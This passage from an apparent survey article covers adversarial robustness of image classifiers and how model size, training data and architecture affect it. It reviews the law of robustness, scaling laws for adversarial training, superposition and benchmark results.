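2. By isoperimetry, the function is close to its average almost everywhere, and that average cannot be close to both values. The probability of at least one of the two values is therefore no more than about $e^{-d/L^2}$.
3. The probability that the function fits all $n$ examples is then at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
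4. With $N$ functions to choose from, the probability that any of them fits is at most $N e^{-nd/L^2}$. This is tiny unless $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/\log N}$.
5. A fine grid of settings for $p$ bounded parameters approximates every function in the class, and for this grid $\log N$ is about $p$, up to logarithmic factors.

The result is close to the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so a function can fit any labels with one smooth bump per training example, scaled by that example's label. Storing the examples takes $n(d+1)$ parameters, and the Lipschitz constant stays moderate. With fewer parameters, the same construction works after projecting the inputs onto $p/n$ dimensions, but the function is steeper. Such a function is only a lookup table that resists small changes to the training examples but returns zero for inputs far from all of them.

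### What the formula gives for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 3,072 input dimensions, so $nd$ is about 154 million. But natural images vary along far fewer dimensions, and Salvatore and colleagues estimated about 20 for those in CIFAR-10. The table gives $\sqrt{nd/p}$ for both values of $d$.

| Parameters | $d = 3{,}072$ | $d = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 4.5 |
| 6 million | 5.1 | 0.41 |
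| 316 million | 0.70 | 0.06 |

A network with 6 million parameters is too small for a smooth fit if the law uses the full dimension, but has several times more parameters than it needs if the law uses the intrinsic dimension. Bubeck and Sellke proved the law with intrinsic dimension for certain positively curved manifolds and hoped it would hold more widely. The scale of the manifold also matters. For example, a sphere with radius $r$ below 1 behaves as if it had $d/r^2$ dimensions.

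The omitted constants matter just as much. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, gives a version with explicit but unoptimised constants, including a factor of 1/512. Even with the most favourable values of the other terms for Gaussian-like data, his theorem gives a lower bound of less than 0.06 on the Lipschitz constant for 50,000 parameters and CIFAR-10's full dimension. The law therefore predicts how the required size grows with $n$ and $d$, but it gives no reliable parameter count for a particular dataset.

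Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, a prediction they called highly speculative. They assumed that the effective dimension of ImageNet is about a hundredth of its pixel count. The robustly trained ImageNet networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion parameters.

### Which models and data the law covers

A function with a large Lipschitz constant is steep somewhere, but not necessarily near a typical image. According to Bubeck and Sellke, a function can fit the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. The law also concerns $L_2$ distances, although they expected a version for $L_\infty$ to hold.

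It is unclear what counts as noise in a dataset whose labels are mostly correct. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively suggested that it is the part of the task that good models still get wrong. A model can avoid the law's conclusion if training stops before the error falls below the noise level. Compressing a large network into a small one is not a practical way to avoid it, because the size of the original network changes the bound only by a logarithmic factor.

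Fitting the training data smoothly does not ensure robustness on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who moves each input by up to $\rho$. If the function has Lipschitz constant $L$, its output changes by at most $L\rho$, so a squared training error of $e$ rises to at most $(\sqrt{e} + L\rho)^2$. With noise variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, $e = 0.09$ and $L\rho = 0.1$, the error on attacked training examples is at most 0.16, while the error on new examples is at least 0.25 even without an attack. A smooth function that has fitted noise can therefore look considerably more robust on its training set than on new data.

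Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) relaxed the assumption of isoperimetry in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*. For arbitrary data in a bounded region, they proved a lower bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, which lacks the factor $\sqrt{d}$. They also proved a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ that holds for any number of parameters. For CIFAR-10 at its full dimension, $n^{1/d}$ is only 1.004, so this bound matters mainly when the number of examples is exponentially large in the dimension. More and colleagues found that an analysis based on robust loss gives the same order, $n^{1/d}$, unless it considers only functions with small errors, in which case the bound depends on $\rho$.

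Peter's extensions keep the rate $\sqrt{nd/p}$ under weaker conditions. One allows data whose concentration is exponential instead of Gaussian, provided that $p$ is not too large compared with $n$. Another covers mixtures in which some components are much more concentrated than others, and uses their average instead of the worst case. A third covers successive examples that depend on each other, as in a Markov chain. The fourth covers functions with $K$ outputs, such as a network with one score per class. Its lower bound on the usual Lipschitz constant is weaker by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, or about 3.2 for ten classes, unless the noise is independent of the input. Peter also reports that in July 2026 Shmalo proved, up to a logarithmic factor, the original conjecture behind the law, which concerned two-layer networks with weights of any size.

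### From the slope of a score to the margin of a classifier

The law of robustness applies to numerical predictions and doesn't carry over directly to classifiers. Rescaling a classifier's score changes its Lipschitz constant without moving the boundary, because only the score's sign determines the class. In regression, the labels prevent such rescaling because the function has to reach values near $+1$ and $-1$. Using the label itself as the classifier's output doesn't solve this problem, since the label jumps at the boundary and has no finite Lipschitz constant.

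von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore replaced the Lipschitz constant with the average margin, which they call class stability:

$$S(f) = \mathbb{E}[h_f(x)],$$

where $h_f(x)$ is the margin at $x$. Class stability depends only on the boundary, so rescaling the scores has no effect on it.

Their theorem covers a finite set $F$ of two-class classifiers and uses $\log|F|$ in place of the number of parameters. It assumes isoperimetry and some mild regularity conditions, and requires $\log|F|$ to be at least $n$. Suppose that even the best classifier in the set has an error rate of $R^*$ on new data, and that another classifier has a training error at least $\epsilon$ below $R^*$. With high probability, its class stability is less than the larger of

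$$\frac{3K}{\epsilon}\sqrt{\frac{c\log|F|}{nd}} \quad \text{and} \quad \sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\log\frac{6K}{\epsilon}}.$$

Here $c$ measures how weakly the data is concentrated, and $K$ is an unspecified constant. If we write $p$ for $\log|F|$ and ignore the constants, the average margin is at most about $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$. The limits for CIFAR-10 are then the reciprocals of the Lipschitz constants in the table above. With the full dimension, these limits are 0.018 for $p = 50{,}000$ and 0.2 for $p = 6$ million, on a scale where a typical image has a norm of about 1.

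The restriction to finite sets is less severe than it sounds, because a network that stores $p$ parameters with 32 bits each can represent at most $2^{32p}$ classifiers, so $\log|F|$ is at most about $22p$. The theorem also applies to networks with discontinuous scores.

Two networks with almost the same continuous parameters can give opposite labels, as the scores $0.01\tanh(x)$ and $-0.01\tanh(x)$ do. Von Berg and colleagues therefore needed a different measure for networks with continuous parameters. They used normalised co-stability, the average of $|g(x)|/\text{Lip}(g)$, where $g$ is the score. As in certification, this ratio never exceeds the true margin. The theorem for continuous parameters puts an upper limit on the ratio, so it doesn't rule out a larger average margin. The ratio can be small just because the score is steep in some region far from the data.

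### Wider networks and the length of training

Von Berg and colleagues tested the relationship on fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers, each with 128 to 2,048 units. They trained the networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to at least 99% training accuracy, with five random seeds. They then estimated class stability with several $L_2$ attacks, including DeepFool and PGD. If no attack succeeded within a distance of 2, they recorded the margin as 2. This cap underestimates some margins, mostly those of the largest networks. Other margins are overestimated because attacks don't always find the nearest adversarial example.

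On CIFAR-10, class stability rose with network width and then levelled off, roughly as test accuracy did. Convolutional networks showed a similar rise, as did MNIST networks with step activations, which make the networks' scores discontinuous. Weight norms did not track test accuracy in the same way.

The team attributed the levelling-off to the best possible classifier having a finite average margin, which could not be increased without reducing accuracy. But the fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, so at most they approached the best classifier of their own type. The widest, with eight layers, had about 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of $nd$. The theorem gives only an upper limit on stability, so it does not explain why the curve flattened at that size.

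Contrary to the trend, the class stability of eight-layer networks on MNIST fell as width increased from the smallest sizes. The narrow networks needed up to seven epochs (passes through the training set) to reach 99% accuracy, while the widest needed only two. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, can keep pushing the boundary away from training examples after they are classified correctly, so the narrow networks had more time to increase their margins.

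Two follow-up experiments supported this explanation. When the researchers trained every network for seven epochs, stability rose with width across the whole range. When they instead extended the range of widths to 16,384 units, the rise reappeared among the wider networks, which needed similar amounts of training. Comparisons of model size can therefore mislead if training stops at a fixed accuracy.

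The team also trained networks on a simple task with 784-dimensional Gaussian data. With low variance, stability rose with width and levelled off, but with high variance it eventually fell in the widest networks. They took this as a sign that the benefit of width depends on how concentrated the data is. The result is consistent with the theorem, because higher variance increases $c$ and so raises the upper limit, but it shows that actual margins can shrink even when the theorem allows larger ones.

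### Why size is not sufficient

These laws show that a small network cannot fit noisy data with a robust boundary, but they don't show that a large one will. Paiton and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 has roughly 270 million parameters, which exceeds $nd$ for CIFAR-10 even when $d$ is the full input dimension. After standard training, its boundary was about as close to the images as the much smaller ResNet-50's. Standard training rewards correct labels on unaltered images, so it can produce a fragile boundary even when the network could represent a robust one.

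Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues that random features models remain non-robust at every size, by the sensitivity measure used in their paper. In these models, the first layer is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. For a different simplified model, based on the neural tangent kernel, about $nd$ parameters were enough for robustness. Robustness therefore depends on how training can use the parameters as well as on how many there are.

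### More features than dimensions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that networks are vulnerable because of how they use their limited capacity. They start from the idea that a layer represents each feature, such as a texture or a wheel, as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer with 500 units has room for only 500 perpendicular directions. But if most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can represent many more by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

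Superposition causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, overlapping features also appear slightly active. A network can suppress this with a negative bias, which sets a threshold that a feature must exceed before it counts. On ordinary inputs, only a few features are active and their interference is usually small. But an attacker can activate many features at once, with signs chosen so that all the interference pushes in the same direction. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1 and the attacker changes each one by 0.05, each contributes only 0.005, but together they change the target by 0.5. Small contributions add up in the same way in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, but superposition gives a reason why so many of them exist.

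If this is correct, a network can become robust only by storing fewer features or by growing larger so that its features overlap less. It would also explain why size alone is not enough, since standard training could fill a larger network with more features instead of separating the existing ones.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When features are absent more often, such a network stores more of them per hidden unit, which increases superposition. They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature was present from 10% to 100% of the time, then attacked them with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where features were arranged in opposite pairs. With a different attack, the correlation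 between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

Training the same designs on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs reduced both vulnerability and superposition. In one example, the average interference between features was about half that of the ordinary network. Networks trained this way were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the overlapping features probably matters too.

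The small networks give the clearest evidence, but they reconstruct their inputs and have no decision boundary. The researchers also controlled superposition by changing the data, so the two varied together. They argue that the change in the data should have weakened the trend, not created it.

For image classifiers the evidence is indirect, because nobody can yet list all the features a real network stores. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of learned features. They applied them to ImageNet versions of ResNet-18 adversarially trained at $L_2$ budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. At the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that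 robust networks discard information, so their activations vary in fewer directions and are easier to rebuild, however much their features overlap.

Attacked images also activated more features. In the last stage of the network, the average number rose from 126 for clean images to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under the one-step attack. The theory predicts an increase, though an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations might also use more features to describe any unusual input.

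Ilyas and colleagues found that a network can learn from mislabelled adversarial images. Gorton and Lewis suggest that this happens because the perturbations contain mixtures of useful features that interfere with one another. This explanation would apply between separately trained networks only if their features overlapped in similar ways, which the experiments did not test. Gorton and Lewis also could not reduce superposition directly in ResNet-18 to check whether its margins grew. They acknowledge that without such an experiment they cannot tell how much superposition contributes to the vulnerability of real networks.

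## What larger models have achieved in experiments

Experiments on model size seem to contradict one another. Larger networks were more robust in some experiments, but no more robust or easier to fool in others. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers trained the networks and which attacks they used.

### The first experiments on capacity

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues varied capacity by repeatedly doubling the size of a simple convolutional network for MNIST and making the layers of a CIFAR-10 network ten times wider. They trained the networks on unaltered images, examples from the one-step attack, or examples from PGD.

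Under PGD training, small networks could fail to learn anything meaningful, or gain some robustness only by losing accuracy on unaltered images. This can happen because min-max training minimises the loss on attacked images. With ten classes, a network that ignores its input and gives every class a probability of 10% has a cross-entropy loss of $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$, whatever the attacker does. If a small network that uses its input gives the correct class a probability of only 5% after a typical attack, its loss is about 3.0, so training favours the network that ignores its input.

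With standard training, larger networks resisted the one-step attack better. The survey *Security Matters* (2018) concluded that capacity alone helps, and called it widely accepted that shallow models are more vulnerable than deep ones.

A larger network may also have higher robust accuracy simply because it makes fewer mistakes on unperturbed images. In the comparison with CURE, for instance, the adversarially trained WideResNet had higher robust accuracy than the smaller ResNet-18. But PGD failed on only 52% of the images that the WideResNet had classified correctly, compared with about 55% for the ResNet-18. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) similarly reported that robust regularisation, the part of training that keeps predictions steady when an image changes slightly, worked less well in wider networks.

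A network can also be too wide for its dataset. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) trained MNIST networks to minimise a proven upper limit on their error rate under attack. At a budget of 0.1, making the network eight times wider lowered this limit from 6.51% to 4.79%, but doubling that width raised it to 5.27%. The paper attributes the rise to overfitting. Clean error rose only from 1.32% to 1.36% with that doubling, so a looser proof for the widest network may instead explain part of the increase.

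### Larger networks with standard training

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, tested whether greater capacity improves robustness without adversarial training. They widened a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers in steps, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They counted only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack, so differences in clean accuracy did not directly affect the score.

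Wider networks changed their predictions less often under the one-step attack and PGD. They did no better under the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for the smallest $L_2$ perturbation that changes the label, using its own objective instead of the training loss. Sun and colleagues concluded that greater capacity does not provide real robustness.

They also found that the loss gradient at a typical image shrank as the network grew. A small gradient alone should not hinder the one-step attack or PGD, since both use only its sign. But when a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient can become so small that a computer rounds it to zero, which leaves the attack no sign to use. The wider networks may therefore have benefited from gradient masking, and so may the larger standard networks that resisted Mądry and colleagues' one-step attack. Paiton and colleagues' boundary measurements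 support this interpretation, because their two networks with standard training had similar boundary distances even though one was much larger.

Sun and colleagues found that a convolutional network withstood every attack better than logistic regression or a linear SVM, which agrees with the older view that very simple models are more vulnerable. However, a convolutional network differs from a linear classifier in much more than number of parameters, and the linear models were also far less accurate on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

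### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Language-model developers use scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues fitted such laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, using eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters.

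CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the team generated 5 million to 100 million synthetic ones for each run. They varied image quality by changing the generator and the number of steps it took to produce an image. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. Their seven image sources had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. Each network saw almost every image only once, so the results show the value of new data rather than repetition.

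Each adversarial training step took about nine times as much computation as a standard step, which takes roughly as much as three forward passes through the network. The ten-step PGD attack took the equivalent of 21 forward passes, and calculating the loss and updating the network took another six.

If $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images and $F$ their FID, the team's main formula for the test loss is

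$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E(1+F)^{\eta}.$$

The loss combines performance on clean and attacked images. It is the sum of a term that shrinks as the network grows, a term that shrinks as the dataset grows, and a floor that remains even with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Lower-quality images raise the floor, so using more of them cannot fully compensate. The fitted floor was 0.48 for perfect synthetic images and 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76.

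The team estimated the main constants from 40 runs on the best synthetic data and the quality exponents from runs on three other sources. The formula predicted the loss well for two held-out sources. It fit poorly when they included the lowest-quality source, so they developed a more complicated version that covered all seven sources.

### How large a network should be for its data

Computation grows in proportion to $N \times D$, so a fixed amount can be used for a larger network or for more images. Under that constraint, the formula is minimised when network size grows as computation to the power 0.48 and dataset size as computation to the power 0.52. With 100 times as much computation, the network should be about 9 times larger and the dataset about 11 times larger. The law of robustness also links the required network size to the number of examples, although it concerns models that fit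 noisy labels. A separate fit for the poorest images favoured larger networks over more data.

These calculations suggested that the previous record holder, a WideResNet with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. The team used the same amount of computation to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one percentage point more than the larger network. Their best model, WideResNet-94-16, trained on 500 million images, reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. For a given amount of computation, increasing model size helped most when the training data grew too.

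### The predicted limit near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated the formula to perfect images and unlimited computation, and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They estimated that reaching human performance, which they also put near 90%, would take about $10^{30}$ operations even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. 25,000 high-end GPUs of the time would need about 3,000 years to do this. Training their best model took a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

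The largest combination of network and dataset used to fit the laws comes to about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations, so the estimate for human performance extrapolates by a factor of about four billion. It also assumes current training methods, and a more efficient method would change the constants in the laws.

The floor partly depends on the choice of formula. The team also fitted a simple power law, without a floor, to the lowest losses achieved at each level of computation. For images with an FID of 1.76, it predicted a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ operations, already below the main formula's floor of 0.56 for those images. The more complicated formula gave a floor of 0.55. The two formulas with a floor give similar values for it, but its existence is an assumption built into both.

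### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

A limit below 100% would make sense if some attacks changed what a picture shows. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network had misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the clean versions.

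The people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images on average, and GPT-4 correctly labelled 44%. If people would also correctly label the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

The team called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers identified its original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network, for instance because the attack had turned one animal into a recognisable picture of another. The rest showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%, and the estimate for people was 96.46%.

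An $L_\infty$ perturbation within a budget of 8/255 can therefore change an image's true class, at least for small CIFAR-10 images and a robust network. This matters more as networks become more robust, because attacks on them have to make more meaningful changes to the image.

The exact number of invalid images is less certain. All three people were on the research team. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions of these images, so some of their errors had nothing to do with the attack. The attack was designed to fool the network, not people, so the 90.46% doesn't measure human robustness. Its agreement with the predicted plateau supports the idea of a limit but could be partly a coincidence.

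### The best listed models and their accuracy cost

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models with that of standard models. The best CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 had 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy. Like Bartoldson and colleagues' best model, it is a WideResNet-94-16, but a modification called MeanSparse was applied after training to make its internal features sparser. Its lead of about 1.6 points in robust accuracy therefore did not require a larger architecture. The newest model in the leaderboard data dates from 2024.

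The last column of this table gives the average loss of clean accuracy across the robust models that Bunzel could compare with a standard model of identical architecture.

| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy of best model | Clean accuracy of best model | Average clean accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 4.04 points |
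| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 13.96 points |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 8.52 points |

The shortfall in robustness and the loss of accuracy are both much larger on CIFAR-100, which has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of 10. Success with ten classes therefore doesn't reliably predict success on harder tasks.

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the average loss in accuracy is 7.59 points if the comparison also includes models matched to a similar architecture. Those looser matches are less reliable. For example, Bunzel reports that the best CIFAR-100 model falls 20.21 points short of its match, which implies that the match has a standard accuracy of 95.34%. Bunzel gives the same figure for that matched architecture on CIFAR-10, so it is probably a mistake.

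These averages also include many older models. The best CIFAR-10 model at 8/255, a WideResNet-94-16, had clean accuracy 5.90 points below the 99.50% of the best standard model of any design. No published result exists for a WideResNet-94-16 with standard training, so these data don't show how much of the difference comes from adversarial training and how much from the architecture.

### Growing a network during training

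The path that training takes may explain part of this difference between networks of the same size. In *GRAPE*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether an adversarially trained network becomes more robust if it starts small and grows. They used ResNet-18, which has eight blocks, and started each block at a quarter of its usual internal width. Each growth step made one block about 15% wider, so ten steps on the same block brought it to full width. The new units began with outgoing weights of zero, so adding them did not immediately change the network's predictions.

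In the guided version, called GRAPE, the team chose which block to enlarge by running adversarial examples through the network. They estimated how many independent directions each block's output used, divided this by the block's internal width, and enlarged the block with the highest ratio. GRAPE also includes stabilisation, an extra training term that makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights. Separate runs show what each part contributes on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

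| ResNet-18 training | Relative parameter count | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size throughout | 1.00 | 82.74% | 51.70% |
| Guided growth | 0.75 | 82.82% | 53.28% |
| Full size, with stabilisation | 1.00 | 81.71% | 56.05% |
| Growth in a fixed order, with stabilisation | 1.00 | 82.51% | 56.52% |
| Guided growth, with stabilisation (GRAPE) | 0.79 | 82.43% | 56.94% |

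GRAPE improved on ordinary adversarial training by 5.24 points, but stabilisation alone accounts for 4.35 of them. Gradual growth to the same final architecture added 0.47, and guiding the growth added another 0.42. With 10,000 test images, each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about half a point, so these last two gains could be due to chance. The evidence for growth is stronger without stabilisation, where growth added 1.58 points.

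The final networks used almost the same amount of computation to classify an image, but Ye and colleagues did not match the computation used for training. They also left testing with AutoAttack to future work. The clearest result is that GRAPE used 21% fewer parameters than the full-size network without losing accuracy under PGD, so parameter count alone is a poor measure of robustness.

### Corruptions and masks instead of worst-case attacks

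Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 existing vision models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. They used six kinds of altered images: random changes of colour, contrast or brightness, two families of geometric masks, manipulated objects, common corruptions such as blur, and artistic renditions. For each model, they estimated the share of correctly classified images that it got wrong after the change. Averaged over the six kinds, this failure rate, in per cent, followed

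$$141.18 - 13.39 \log_{10} N.$$

A model with ten times as many parameters therefore had a failure rate about 13 percentage points lower. The formula gives a failure rate of about 42% for ResNet-50, with 25.6 million parameters, and 20% for the largest DINOv2 model, with 1.14 billion. The DINOv2 model actually failed 10.3% of the time, so size leaves much unexplained. Larger models also tended to have more training data, but accounting for this reduced the benefit of a tenfold increase in size only slightly, to 12.5 points. The models still differed in architecture, training method and data quality, so the trend does not isolate the effect of size.

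The team called all these changes adversarial attacks, but none was made by searching for a particular model's nearest error. A model's failure rate on such images can fall even if its margin grows only slightly. By Ford and colleagues' formula for a flat boundary, reducing the error rate in Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ from 1% to 0.1% increases the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.31. The result is therefore good evidence that the larger models handle visible changes better, but weak evidence about worst-case perturbations. Zimmerli and colleagues proposed gradient-based attacks as a next step.

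In these experiments, additional training could also substitute for a larger model. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on images covered with geometric masks classified such images almost as accurately as humans, whereas the original ResNet-50 failed even when the masks were faint. The improvement did not extend to masks in colours the model had not seen in training.

### Deeper networks for detecting intrusions

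A network-intrusion detector labels computer traffic as harmless or malicious from measurements of each connection. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 detector configurations with one to five hidden layers, 12 to 123 input features and three activation functions. They found that the average success rate of the one-step attack, PGD and a similar iterative attack rose with the number of hidden layers.

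Classifying this traffic takes much less capacity than classifying images. A network with 30 input features and one hidden layer already classified 99.94% of unaltered traffic correctly, so extra layers could correct very few additional errors. They could still make the scores steeper or bend the boundary, and standard training does not penalise either. But under PGD training on images, a small network may be unable to represent any useful boundary. Adding layers also added parameters, so the experiment does not separate the effect of depth from that of total size, or show how capacity should be divided among the layers.

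The paper recommends a network with one hidden layer, about 30 features and ReLU activations. At a budget of 0.5, attacks succeeded against it less than 30% of the time, compared with over 50% for deeper ReLU networks with adversarial training. But the deeper networks used all the features, which gave the attacker about four times as many values to change, so the comparison cannot show that a shallow design is better than adversarial training.

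elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the advantage of ReLU to gradient masking, since its derivative is zero for negative inputs. If that is right, attacks may have failed because they could not find nearby errors, and an attack that needs no gradients might succeed. Masking by ReLU does not fully explain the effect of depth, however, because networks with the other two activation functions also became more vulnerable as layers were added. All the results come from one dataset, and the attacks could change features in ways that real traffic might not allow.

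### Which combinations the results cover

The studies that varied size tested different combinations of training and attack:

| Study | Sizes compared | Training | Attack or test | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | Small to wide image networks | PGD | PGD | Made learning possible |
| *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* | MNIST networks up to 16 times wider | Minimising a proven error limit | The proven limit | Helped, then hurt |
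| Sun and colleagues | Image networks of increasing width | Standard | One-step and PGD | Helped |
| Sun and colleagues | The same networks | Standard | CW | Did not help |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 6 million to 316 million parameters | Adversarial, with synthetic data | 40-step PGD | Helped most when data grew too |
| Zimmerli and colleagues | 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters | Various, without adversarial training | Corruptions, masks and style changes | Helped |
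| elShehaby and Matrawy | One to five hidden layers | Standard | One-step, PGD and a similar attack | Hurt |

The strongest evidence that size improves worst-case robustness comes from adversarially trained networks with plenty of data, but it covers only one architecture family, one small-image dataset and one perturbation budget. The 2.9-billion-parameter model is about nine times larger than any network used to fit the scaling laws, but it was not tested against gradient-based attacks.

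## Which architectural components change robustness

Networks with the same number of parameters can differ considerably in robust accuracy. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang et al., 2021) compares 125 adversarially trained versions of one CIFAR-10 network that differ only in how many layers each part has. Among those with about 20 million parameters, accuracy under PGD attack varied by about six percentage points, and some were more robust than networks with more than 80 million parameters.

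### Depth and width in each stage

The network was WideResNet-34-10, which has 15 blocks of two convolutional layers each, arranged in three stages of five. Resolution falls from one stage to the next. A stage's depth is its number of blocks, and its width is the number of filters in each layer.

Huang and colleagues tested all 125 combinations of one, three, five, seven or nine blocks in each of a network's three stages. The standard arrangement ranked 45th for robustness. The most robust network had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the third, and half as many parameters as the standard one. The top five all had one or three blocks in the last stage.

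Narrowing the last stage to 40% of its usual width worked equally well, raising accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 from about 52% to between 54% and 55% with only 17 million parameters. Removing the last stage lowered accuracy by two points. When the whole narrowed network was widened to 68 million parameters, it outperformed a standard WideResNet of similar size under AutoAttack. The gain was between 0.9 and 1.6 points for three variants of adversarial training, and 0.6 points when training included 500,000 extra images.

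Their explanation is based on the Lipschitz constant. For a fully connected network with $h_j$ units in layer $j$ and random Gaussian weights with standard deviation $\sigma_j$, they proved that the expected constant is at most

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\left(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\right)\sigma_j.$$

With 100 units per layer and $\sigma_j = 0.05$, each layer contributes a factor of 1. With 400 units, each contributes a factor of 2, so ten layers give a bound of 1,024. However, common initialisation schemes make $\sigma_j$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{h}$, so the bound depends on depth but not width. The formula also gives only an upper bound and treats all layers alike, so it can't explain why the last stage matters most.

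Huang and colleagues attacked each test image on trained networks and divided the change in the network's scores by the size of the perturbation. Narrowing the last stage reduced this ratio for the whole network, while narrowing the first stage reduced it only within that stage. Narrowing the second stage also reduced the ratio for the whole network but did not improve robustness, so a smaller ratio is not enough to make a network more robust.

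Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, looked for a rule that applies to networks with any number of stages. They sampled random designs with about 26 million parameters, trained them adversarially on ImageNet, and compared their robustness with their ratio of width to depth, averaged over all stages but the last. The most robust designs had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. ResNet-50 has widths of 64, 128 and 256 and depths of 3, 4 and 6 in its first three stages, for a ratio of 32. The team's deeper, narrower replacement has widths of 36, 72 and 140 and depths of 5, 8 and 13, for a ratio of 9.

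They then added three more changes, one at a time. First, they altered the stem, the opening layers that shrink the image. Next, they inserted squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which average each channel over the image and use these averages to set every channel's weight. Finally, they replaced ReLU with a smooth activation function. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, with attacks at 4/255.

| ResNet-50, changes added in turn | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10-step PGD |
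|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| New depths and widths | 57.85% | 33.87% |
| New stem | 58.00% | 34.90% |
| Squeeze-and-excitation blocks | 60.22% | 36.43% |
| Smooth activation function | 62.02% | 39.65% |

The parameter count rose only from 25.7 to 26.2 million. The first row of changes doesn't isolate the effect of the width-to-depth ratio, because the new design also has a single block in its last stage, as does Huang and colleagues' best network.

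On CIFAR-10, the combined changes helped less as networks and datasets grew. With a million synthetic training images, they raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.45 points for a WideResNet with 37 million parameters, but by 1.31 points for one with 267 million. With 50 million synthetic images, the larger network gained 0.38 points, from 70.69% to 71.07%, which is less than the sampling error of either figure. These shrinking gains may mean that a good architecture partly compensates for a shortage of data or parameters.

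### Smooth activation functions

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) argued that this jump is especially harmful in adversarial training, which uses gradients both to construct the attack and to update the network.

To separate the two uses, they kept ReLU for computing the network's output but replaced its slope in the gradient calculation. The replacement came from a smooth approximation called parametric softplus:

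$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1+e^{\alpha x}), \qquad f'(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}.$$

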